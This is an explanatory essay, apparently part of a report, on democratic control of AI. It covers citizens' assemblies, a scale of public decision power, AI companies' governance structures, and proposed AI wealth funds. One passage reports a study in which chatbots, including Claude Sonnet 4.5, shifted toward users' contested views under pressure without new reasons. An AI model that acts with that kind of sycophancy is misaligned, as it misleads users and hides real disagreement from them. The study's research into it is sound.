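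*Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) derives rights from the same principle as democracy. People disagree about justice and about how to live, but a society can still treat them as equals in a way that each of them can see. It does so by settling shared questions through democratic votes and leaving people free to make decisions about their own lives, with rights to conscience, expression, association and privacy. Everyone also needs a minimum of economic resources. On this account, a vote has authority because it treats citizens as equals, so a vote that clearly violates their basic rights has no authority. The 99 could not appeal to democracy to justify keeping their neighbour out of the clinics.

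The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objected that this principle of public equality is itself sectarian. Christiano answered that it is a minimal standard, which would stop being widely acceptable if it were stretched to cover much more. That seems right, though the argument still needs a moral premise. It assumes that people are equals, which someone who believes in a natural hierarchy will reject. But it doesn't assume that a religious life is better than a secular one, or that health matters more than language, so basic rights don't require a single conception of the good. They also leave most of the budget undecided. Public equality would forbid clinics to turn away speakers of the minority language, but it probably wouldn't entitle those speakers to $15 million.

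Someone, usually a court, has to enforce the limits. Christiano would give judges this power only if they reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He wasn't sure that American courts do this. Even when a court is right to intervene, he thinks something is lost, because it would have been better for the elected assembly to make the just decision itself.

### An experiment in which everyone lost

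Most people who lose a democratic vote have not had their rights violated. If the fund pays for clinics and retraining but not language tools, the fifteen may still obey the decision and vote again next time, or they may conclude that the process is a sham. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept an outcome they opposed. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from the other side makes losers' consent more likely.

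They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and experiences of work. All participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

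About half of each group then explored a map of the people who had given interviews. A language model had used the transcripts to place each person by their predicted support for the proposal and the relevance of their experiences. Its predictions matched people's stated positions 82% of the time. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They could read about each person's life and hear recordings of their voice. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. The other half went straight from voting to the result.

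The result always went against the participant. The researchers told supporters of a higher minimum wage that it had failed and told opponents that it had passed. They also chose which profiles appeared on the map so that the average opinion matched the announced result.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Each column shows the effect of the map or the interview on people who had only that one.

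| Outcome | Effect of the map | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the decisions came about | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| Trusted the process | +0.71 | +0.19 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Felt heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |
| Said they had learned about the topics | +0.93 | +0.47 |
| Willing to interact with other participants | −0.14 | +0.05 |

The map clearly improved trust and understanding, and it made people see the other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller and less certain. Of the five questions in that measure, the one closest to losers' consent asked whether people would still follow decisions they disagreed with. The map raised those answers by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. Support for the policies did not measurably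 change either.

The map also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt more invested and taken defeat harder. If so, assembly members who give up several weekends may find a loss harder to accept than people who only voted.

A more serious problem is that people came to trust a process that didn't deserve it. The researchers had fixed the results in advance, yet participants who saw the map agreed much more strongly that the votes were legitimate. Fixing the results was a reasonable way to study losing, but the participants' reaction shows how easily an organiser could manufacture consent. Participants also had nothing real at stake, such as their wages. The experiment is good evidence that hearing opponents' stories can make a defeat feel fairer, but little evidence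 that losers will comply.

In follow-up interviews, 22 participants said what they had found lacking. One complained that majority support was not a reason, because it didn't show whether a policy would be good for business. Others asked for vote counts, a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed, and a chance to revise proposals or vote again. An organiser could provide all of these without any AI.

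### Minority reports and scheduled review

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that in conversations with chatbots, disagreement about values should stay visible and people should be able to see why a position changed. A chatbot that agrees with everyone will express a wide range of views across all its conversations, but no user will meet an opposing one. If the sixty and the fifteen each asked it about the fund, both groups might conclude that any sensible person would agree with them.

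The researchers wrote 198 short exchanges in which a user makes a contestable claim and then insists on it without offering new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73% of the time, and only 18% of its changes of position rested on a new reason. GPT-4o did worse on 100 of the exchanges. Both models are now old and the test was small, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between giving way to reasons and giving way to pressure is still useful, and also applies to citizens' panels.

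Suppose the panel of twelve votes nine to three to spend $75 million on health and $25 million on retraining. From the vote alone, parliament would learn only that the language tools lost. In a published minority report, the three dissenters could explain that the disagreement was partly factual. The nine expected commercial software to handle the language well within two years, so they saw no need to fund the tools. The three doubted this, and they also thought the language worth preserving whatever the software could do. They might add that one member joined the nine because new evidence persuaded her, and another only to end the deliberations.

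Parliament could then check the forecast, and the other speakers of the language would know that somebody had made their case. The environmental appendix in Snohomish County did something similar. But a majority might find it easier to print a dissent than to compromise, and in a small community everyone could guess who had written it. Whoever edits the report also has power, so the dissenters should write it themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that even their own test for a good reason favours cited evidence and could undervalue oral and indigenous traditions.

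A minority report is more useful if the decision comes up for review on a fixed date. The panel could agree that if software still mistranslates more than one medical sentence in twenty after two years, parliament must reconsider the language tools. The fifteen would then have a reason to accept the first decision, since it isn't final and they know what evidence could reverse it. Without such a condition, the same majority could vote the same way again.

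Review makes planning harder for the winners. A clinic can't easily hire nurses or sign a lease if its money may stop in two years, so the citizens might guarantee existing projects and review only new spending. A review may also come too late to prevent some losses. If the best speakers of the language are in their eighties, many of them may die before a review in two years could approve recording them. Those who lost the vote could point this out in a minority report, which might persuade the nine to pay for the recordings now and leave the rest of the language project until the review.

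## How public decisions come to bind companies and governments

The panel of twelve could write a careful report on the fund, and parliament could still ignore it. To prevent that, someone has to decide, before the panel meets, what force its recommendations will have. Most public exercises on AI have had no binding authority, which is the power to make decisions that others must carry out.

### Six levels, from no say to full control

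*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for measuring how much power a company's management or a government agency has handed to a democratic process. It adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may be used to persuade people.

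| Level | What the public process does | Example: rules on persuasion by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | Participants write the rules, and the company applies them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
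| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the participants' rules unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | A new binding process begins whenever a condition set in advance is met, such as a planned release |
| 5 | Governs the system itself | Public bodies, which check one another, also decide when and how such processes run |

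An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. A company might give the public level 2 power over releasing new models and level 4 power over the rules used in training. It can also limit its commitment, for instance by making a decision binding for only two years.

The assembly in Snohomish County was at level 1, because the county council had promised only to receive its proposals and respond. At level 2, the proposals would have taken effect unless the council acted to stop them. Parliament could move the fund to level 2 by passing a law under which the panel's budget takes effect after 60 days unless members vote it down in public. Parliament could still reject the budget, but could no longer block it by failing to act. Level 2 seems about right for public money, since voters can remove members who misuse the veto. The public can't remove a company's directors, so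 level 2 protects people less when a company holds the veto.

The scale has a weakness, which is that up to level 3 the organisation still chooses the question. A binding vote on a chatbot's name would rank above advice on whether to release a dangerous model. Ovadya and colleagues deal with part of this problem by adding thirteen tests of quality, in three groups:

- Process: whether the decision is representative, informed, deliberative and substantive, whether the process withstands manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand and verify it.
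- Delegation: whether the organisation builds the process into its operations, commits itself to the results, and has the technical and legal means to bind itself.
- Trust: whether the public knows about the process, will take part and accepts it as legitimate, and whether outside watchdogs monitor it.

An organisation that moves up the levels with a poor process may bind itself to a bad decision. If nobody had told the panel of twelve that the country had no midwives to hire, a binding vote for new maternity clinics would waste the money.

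A more representative body can have less power, as two bodies at Meta show. Its Oversight Board, which consists of appointed experts, makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues put those decisions at level 4 but note that the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums aim to be representative but are at level 1. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was arguably a step from level 0 to level 1. The company trained a research model on the public's principles and later used a clause from them in training a released model. The same exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed beforehand how it would merge, edit and accept or reject the principles.

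### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied for these Democratic Inputs grants. One of the winners was Recursive Public, the project that let participants set the agenda on Polis. OpenAI said at the start that it did not, for the time being, intend the results to be binding. In January 2024, it announced a new team to turn the grantees' methods into a way of collecting public input on its models.

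This work led to a larger consultation in 2025 on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests and explain their rankings. It found that their preferences mostly matched the Model Spec, and drew up possible amendments from the cases where they didn't. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let its models write political material tailored to particular audiences, but the company kept its restriction because it feared large-scale political targeting.

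That refusal may well have been right, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it with a reason. But OpenAI's staff chose the requests, turned the rankings into amendments and judged the amendments. The participants could influence how a chatbot answers a difficult question, but they had no chance to say which problems OpenAI should work on or who should benefit first.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The 2025 consultation had given the public no right to a say in the reorganisation, even though it was a much bigger change than the amendments that participants had prompted.

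### What governments do with assemblies' proposals

Governments usually make the final decision too, but a few have given citizens a permanent role. In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, which has about 80,000 residents, passed a decree that created a standing Citizens' Council. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have sat in earlier assemblies, serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects, convenes a citizens' assembly on each, and tracks what happens to its recommendations. Parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects.

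This arrangement doesn't fit neatly into the six levels, because the council can start a process without waiting for a politician to want one, which is a level 4 power, but the assemblies it convenes only advise. The power to start a process is still useful. If the fund had such a council, the fifteen could ask it to take up language tools again next year. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, cites the Belgian council as evidence that such bodies can be effective and popular. It gives no figures, and the council covers only 80,000 people, so the approach may not work in a country of 80 million.

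The best-known figures on adoption come from a 2020 OECD report, which had information on what happened to the recommendations of 55 assemblies and similar processes. Authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in about three quarters of these cases, and none in about one in ten. These figures are encouraging but may overstate adoption, because the OECD had collected 289 cases in all, and authorities that carry out proposals have more reason to report on them than those that don't.

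Such counts also give every recommendation equal weight. Snohomish County could adopt 34 of its assembly's 35 recommendations, a rate of 97%, and drop the one that would let residents sue if their data leaks. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Joan Font and colleagues (2018) found that authorities in Spanish towns and cities were less likely to adopt proposals from participatory processes if those proposals cost a lot or challenged existing policy. An assembly may therefore have a high adoption rate because it recommended inexpensive measures that fit existing policy.

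Politicians' promises have proved unreliable. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. An Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French one, but the government put the assembly's main proposal, to end the constitutional ban on abortion, to a referendum in 2018. Voters, who had the power to change the constitution, approved it by about two to one.

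### Legal devices for binding a company

A parliament can bind officials by passing a law. A company can change its legal structure to make it hard for managers to go back on a commitment. These methods differ mainly in who can enforce them and who can undo them.

| Device | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the charter | Lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit | The directors judge the balance themselves |
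| Special share | Gives its holder a fixed power, such as choosing directors or blocking a sale | It serves whoever holds it |
| Purpose trust | Holds shares or votes for a stated aim | Trustees decide what the aim means |
| Board seats | Give workers or a public council votes on the board | Other directors can outvote a minority |
| Statute | Makes any of these compulsory | A later legislature can repeal it |

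The charter is the weakest of these. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where directors of such companies must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. But Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that a safe harbour protects informed and disinterested directors unless their decision is plainly unreasonable. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery relied on this protection to dismiss a complaint by stockholders of a lending company whose lenders had taken control. It held that the directors had no duty to get the highest possible price.

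The law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to give weight to the public's interests but hardly ever makes them do so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered his suitability, but they could also have sold to him anyway.

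A charter can also change under pressure. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the online marketplace Etsy, which dropped its plan to become a public benefit corporation after investors objected. The Project suggests that an outside organisation could hold a golden share, a special share that lets its holder stop the company if it violates its mission in specified ways. A perpetual purpose trust could also own the company, as one owns the voting stock of the clothing firm Patagonia. Founders find this easiest before they need a lot of capital, since investors are wary of companies they can't control.

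Statutes bind even companies whose owners would never volunteer. German law, for instance, requires companies with more than 2,000 employees to give workers' representatives half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side can still win tied votes through the chair's casting vote.

Ovadya and colleagues reject the view that companies should leave these decisions to governments and concentrate on profit. They argue that profit serves society only where governments make companies pay for the harm they do to others, that AI companies act faster than legislatures and across borders, and that some governments are less democratic than a well-designed company process would be. All of this is true, but a company can also abandon a voluntary process faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Voluntary processes and laws work best together if the law sets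 the minimum requirements.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combines several of these devices. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because, as it explained, a public benefit charter lets directors consider the public but leaves them accountable only to stockholders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company over how its products affect them, but people who never deal with it can't, even though they may lose a job or be harmed in an attack that AI made possible. The Trust is meant to make directors take these people's interests seriously, especially in extreme situations.

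The Trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. The Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter, adds that the company must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence both by choosing directors and giving advice.

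The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, in a statement quoted by the business ethicist Kingston. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so the gap came from their slowness rather than a defect in the design.

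The Trust's membership also changed in 2026. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee and former judge, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In late October, Bernanke and Stubbs served alongside Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs the Trust, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One seat was vacant, and Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving.

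These are accomplished people, and Bernanke knows more than most about economic crises. But the first group included Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment research organisation, and none of the four in October had a comparable background. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general and not for AI safety. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar's move was improper, but trustees who think they might later work for the company have a reason not to annoy its managers, even if they own none of its shares.

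### What the stock market offering changed

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) completed its initial public offering, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, but got very little control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the Trust still elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders receives another special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

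Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the founders hold roughly a tenth of the company's stock but about five times that share of the votes. If most of them can't agree, their special share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses once fewer than three founders have belonged to the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stockholders would then elect about a third of the board at a time, for three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

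Because the Trust controls most of Anthropic's board seats, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent committee nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating committee.

Stockholders' power to change the Trust is harder to establish. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to change it under the original terms. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could instead agree on one with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the third way a failsafe in case the experiment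 went wrong, and the required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power.

loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported later that month that the company had not disclosed the Trust's terms. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In 2023 the obvious danger was that outside investors would dismantle it to make more money. The offering has made that much less likely. But if Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to override the Trust are now the ones whose work it is supposed to check.

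### A purpose with no voters

The Trust represents a purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", rather than an electorate. One advantage is that trustees can consider the interests of foreigners and future people, who can't vote in a country's elections, as easily as anyone else's. Trustees also don't need to win campaigns or please donors, and voters can't remove them in 2028 for a decision that protects people from a catastrophe in 2040.

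But the purpose is as underspecified as "social good". Suppose Anthropic's directors had to choose between spending $100 million on AI for drug discovery and on improving AI in languages that existing systems handle badly. Both would benefit humanity in the long term, so the purpose would permit either. The trustees would have no authority to choose between them. They could replace directors whose priorities they disliked, but only by relying on their own views of what is good. People who disagreed could not vote the trustees out, and the trustees would owe them no explanation.

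The Trust is therefore better suited to preventing recklessness than to deciding how to share benefits. Nearly everyone agrees that a company should not release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a small expert body may be good at insisting on that. But when reasonable people disagree about whose needs come first, five people who choose their own successors have no better claim to decide than the official who wanted sole control over dividing the fund.

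A company could keep the legal device and change who controls it. For example, the trustees might have to fill one of their four board seats with someone nominated by a citizens' assembly, or publish their reasons whenever they rejected an assembly's advice. The fifteen would then have somebody to persuade. The other six directors could outvote the nominee, but she would see the company's plans and could ask about them while they could still be changed.

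The Collective Intelligence Project proposes a stakeholder council, with a rotating membership of experts and members of the public, that could take up a company's most divisive questions. The council might hold a seat on the board or, like Meta's Oversight Board, have a contract with the company, and its decisions might or might not bind the company. The project insists only that the council be independent of the company's leaders. It also proposes separate juries of specialists to judge how serious a problem is when an evaluation of a model gives an unclear result.

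They also want workers, from engineers to support staff, to have more power. The biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Anthropic's new structure includes a class of employee stock that carries votes on only a few matters. Staff often understand a product's risks before anyone else does. But the authors concede that a small number of highly paid employees can't be relied on to act in the public interest when much of their own money is at stake. A worker who plans to buy a house with their shares may be no more willing than an investor to delay a launch. Employee shares also wouldn't give a vote to the displaced workers among the twenty-five, who don't work for the company.

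The proposals leave open the hardest choice, which is whether a council's decisions are binding. A council whose decisions "may or may not be binding" could be anywhere from level 1 to level 3. This is reasonable for proposals that are presented as starting points for experiments, but a company could adopt most of them and keep all its power.

### Is consultation without power just publicity?

Critics call it democracy-washing when a company asks the public for advice, announces that it has listened, and does what it would have done anyway. Arnstein's charge of tokenism was much the same. Participants in a study by Fulay and colleagues came to trust rigged votes, which gives the criticism some experimental support. A company could gain more trust by running a forum better, without giving anything up.

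Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, accept that the early efforts were imperfect but defend them because organisations have to learn how to write usable questions, inform participants and turn the answers into something engineers can apply. The public also has to learn that the process exists and decide whether to trust it. Because taking on too much at once can backfire, Ovadya and colleagues would compare a company with its rivals and its own past instead of with an ideal. They also think the scale can expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are.

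This argument has some merit. If parliament had let its first panel spend $100 million, and the panel had chosen a project that nobody could build, there might never have been a second panel. OpenAI's grants also paid for new methods.

But if trials are preparation for sharing power, companies should share more of it as they gain experience. Meta held its first large forum in 2022, but three years later Ovadya and colleagues still put its forums on AI at level 1. OpenAI moved from funding experiments to amending its Model Spec, which is progress, but it kept the right to refuse any amendment for any reason. Companies have little incentive to go further on their own. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power would hurt companies much less than forced regulation or lost public trust, but they give no figures, and a company may reasonably hope to avoid all three.

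An advisory trial is more credible when the organisation accepts some constraint before it knows the result. It could publish the grounds on which it may reject a proposal, promise to answer each proposal in writing, and let outsiders check after a year what it did. It could also set a date by which a similar decision will move to level 2. For example, Parliament might let the panel of twelve advise on the whole $100 million in the first year and decide how to spend $10 million of it. If the projects the panel chose went reasonably well, the amount it controls could rise to $30 million in the second year unless members of Parliament voted in public to stop the increase.

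## Funds that would hold and pay out AI's gains

The 100 citizens could discuss how to spend $100 million because the money was already public. But most of the money made from AI belongs to companies and their investors, so someone has to transfer part of it before the public can share it. In 2026, companies and politicians proposed funds to do this. The proposals differ in where the money comes from, who owns the fund, who chooses its purposes, who receives the money, and who can remove the decision-makers.

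### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock market offering, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

The size of each step can be read in two ways. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company grows to $3 trillion. If each step is half the baseline, the company has reached four steps, and the fund could hold 13% of the shares, worth $390 billion. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the company has reached only two, at $1.5 trillion and $2.25 trillion, and the fund could hold 9%, worth $270 billion. On either reading, the board could choose to add nothing, leaving the fund with 5%, or $150 billion.

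The founders' shares, about a tenth of the company, were worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price, so the fund's 5% would be worth roughly $70 billion. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. Anthropic estimates that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good once these gifts are included.

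Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay "specific populations" directly. Its main example is workers harmed by changes in the labour market, a problem to which it had already committed $200 million. That would encourage the twenty-five citizens who want retraining. The fifteen could argue that speakers of a neglected language are also a specific population, but they could do little more than write to the company.

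Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Mark Zuckerberg used the same legal form for his 2015 pledge. An American private foundation must normally pay out about 5% of its assets a year, publish its grants and limit its stake in any one business. A limited liability company has none of these obligations. Anthropic did, however, rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

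Anthropic would also own the fund that owns 5% of Anthropic. Nobody outside the company gains anything until the fund sells shares or gives them away, and the other stockholders bear no real cost until then. The shares could also lose value in the meantime. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing, so the fund's value depends on whether that spending pays off.

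On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. Unless Anthropic gives the fund separate governors, the company will control it as its owner, through the company's board. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders can together elect the whole board. The trustees and founders, but not the public, could therefore replace the people in charge of the fund.

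Stockholders' approval may be a weak check. The founders hold a majority of the general votes under Anthropic's new charter, so they could approve the fund alone if it were put to an ordinary vote under that charter. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but they hold a class of stock with no vote on such questions.

The promise still goes well beyond what the law requires, and a company is free to give money away without asking the public first, as donors always have. The objection is to treating the gift as a way of sharing AI's benefits fairly when the company decides what is fair.

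### OpenAI's Foundation and its listening exercise

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a charity controls the company, which is the reverse of Anthropic's arrangement. The charity appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

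On paper, this gives a charitable purpose more power than Anthropic's fund has, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The directors also choose their own successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take the Foundation to court if it abandons its charitable purpose, but they can't tell it to prefer one good cause to another.

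In April 2025, before the restructuring, OpenAI appointed an outside commission to advise on its charitable work. Its members included the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of a large health foundation. The commission heard from more than 500 leaders of non-profits and communities, and reported in July. OpenAI then created a $50 million fund for non-profits and community groups, which had given $40.5 million to 208 organisations by the end of the year.

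In October the Foundation made its first big commitment, $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Both are good causes, and the sixty citizens who favour health would welcome the first. The $50 million fund was 0.2% as large. The consultation seems to have clearly influenced the small grants, but the large ones much less. It was at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale because OpenAI could interpret the advice as it liked.

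OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) recommends a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces, including people who own no investments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the proposal alongside similar ideas from people who agree on little else. President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He also suggested giving everyone an investment account.

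This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because almost anyone can support a fund in which every citizen has a stake, just as almost anyone can support AI for social good. The disagreement starts when someone proposes how much each company should pay and who should vote the shares.

### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a federal fund that would hold stock in AI companies in June 2026. His office's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay by giving the fund half of their stock. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, and to newer companies once they reached that size. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a share of only the AI part.

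The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, according to the summary. Each year 5% of that, or $350 billion, would go to the Treasury. This is about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents, enough to cover the promised payment of $1,000. But the same money is also supposed to help pay for health care, education and housing. Paying every resident $1,000 would leave about $8 billion for all three, or $23 per person.

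A bigger problem is where the $350 billion would come from. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock, and that Sanders expected the money to come from the dividends companies pay to shareholders. He acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Large American companies typically pay dividends of little more than 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per resident.

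The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and computing. Payments could also fall if share prices did. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, argues that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value dropped. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if share prices halved, the 5% payment would drop from about $1,020 to $510 per person, and by then many people might depend on it.

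Seven commissioners would run the fund. Congress would draw up a list of names from both parties, the president would nominate people from it, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would have one member each to represent labour, expertise in managing large funds, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Someone on the commission would therefore have a duty to consider the twenty-five displaced workers, but nobody would have that duty to the fifteen.

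According to Roll Call, the bill authorises annual appropriations from the fund, so Congress, not the commissioners, would decide between cheques and clinics, as it does when spending taxes. Himmelreich's objection that new participatory bodies duplicate existing ones would hardly apply to this arrangement. The commission's main power would be over the companies. It could use its voting shares to block decisions it thought would hurt the public, and Sanders said it could try to stop those that would lead to widespread job losses.

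Its mandate lists five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Suppose an AI company plans to sell software that would replace 50,000 call-centre workers and earn $1 billion a year. The labour member might vote against the plan and the fund manager for it, and both could cite the mandate. Seven people would have to weigh the workers' jobs against payments to everyone else.

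Half of the stock might not give the government as much control as Sanders wants. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary voting shares would carry just under 25% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote the commission on three directors, and the Trust would still choose the other four, so the government could own half the company and elect none of its directors. The summary calls for equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding, which may mean half of every class of share, but it's unclear how the founders would hand over half of a single special share.

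The threshold would also give companies a reason to stay just below it. The owners of a start-up with $190 million in AI sales could lose half their stock if it sold another $10 million. Investors would anticipate this and pay less for shares in any company likely to succeed. A rate that rose gradually with a company's size would reduce the problem but raise less money. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

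### How Alaska and Norway divide their oil money

Governments with oil funds have already faced many of these choices. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its income from mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must invest this money, and legislators can spend only what the investments earn. According to Sanders's summary, the fund holds over $89 billion and paid a dividend of $1,000 per person in 2025.

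Even equal payments required a decision about who deserved them. Alaska first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959. In 1980, a resident of 21 years would have received $1,050 and a resident of one year $50. The US Supreme Court rejected the scheme in 1982 because it treated citizens unequally based on how long they had lived there. Alaska then began paying the same amount to everyone who met a basic residence requirement.

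For decades, a formula in state law tied the dividend to the fund's average earnings. When oil income fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Opponents sued, but the state's highest court ruled that legislators must approve the dividend each year like any other spending. The old formula would have paid roughly $3,800 in 2025, almost four times what Alaskans received.

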